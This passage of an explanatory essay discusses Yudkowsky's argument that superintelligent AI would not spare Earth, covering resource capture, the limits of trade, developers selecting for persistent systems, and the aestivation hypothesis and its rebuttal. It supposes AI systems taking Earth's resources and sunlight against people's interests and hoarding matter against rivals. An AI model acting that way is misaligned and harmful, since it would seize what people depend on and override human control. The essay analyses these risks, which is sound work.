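MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* reproduces Yudkowsky's 2024 reply to a later version of the argument. Yudkowsky argues that a system that surrounded the Sun with collectors wouldn't leave a gap for Earth just because doing so would sacrifice only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

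Trade wouldn't necessarily protect us either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky points out that trading with someone may still yield less than taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many owners that work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that abundance alone would be enough to protect people. It also shows how little concern for people would be enough. He notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight that falls on Earth. For a system that already had the rest of the Sun's output, Earth's sunlight would add less than a billionth of one doubling. If the system's benefit from computation were logarithmic, the slightest liking for people, or the slightest drawback to taking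 their light, would outweigh that gain. If its benefit were proportional to computation, Earth's sunlight would still provide about 7 × 10¹³ brain-equivalents on 2026 hardware, and only a correspondingly large concern would protect it.

Yudkowsky argues that developers would not settle for an AI that takes a few gigawatts and stops there. If a company built an AI that went off to live in the woods on one solar panel, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that persist with hard problems, and competition rewards developers who build them. This argument is about which systems people will choose to build, so it could turn out to be wrong without any change in the physics.

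The order in which an AI takes resources may matter more than the share it finally takes from each place. Earth has only about 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, but a new AI would start here and need mines, factories and power to build the first machines to reach resources elsewhere. It could therefore take Earth's resources first, even if it eventually had the least use for them. The abundance of resources in space would protect people better if the AI could leave early with little equipment, which more efficient computers might help it do.

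### Waiting for a colder universe

A system might also gather resources and leave them unused. In 2017, Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations might already exist but be dormant, saving their energy until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and as the universe expands, its background temperature will fall from about 3 kelvin now to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in roughly a trillion years. A civilization that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it, a gain of 100 doublings.

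Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting doesn't bring this gain. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can get rid of its entropy only by sending heat into the cosmic background. But the universe today is full of systems whose entropy is below its maximum, and a computer can transfer entropy to any of them. The simplest example is a blank memory tape. Swapping an unwanted bit for a blank one uses up one blank bit at any temperature, so the exchange doesn't improve as the universe cools.

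If they are right, a system with a use for computation has no reason to sleep. Even a sleeping system would have reason to collect fuel before the stars burned it and to guard its stores against rivals. It would use very little power for a trillion years while controlling as much matter as it could reach.
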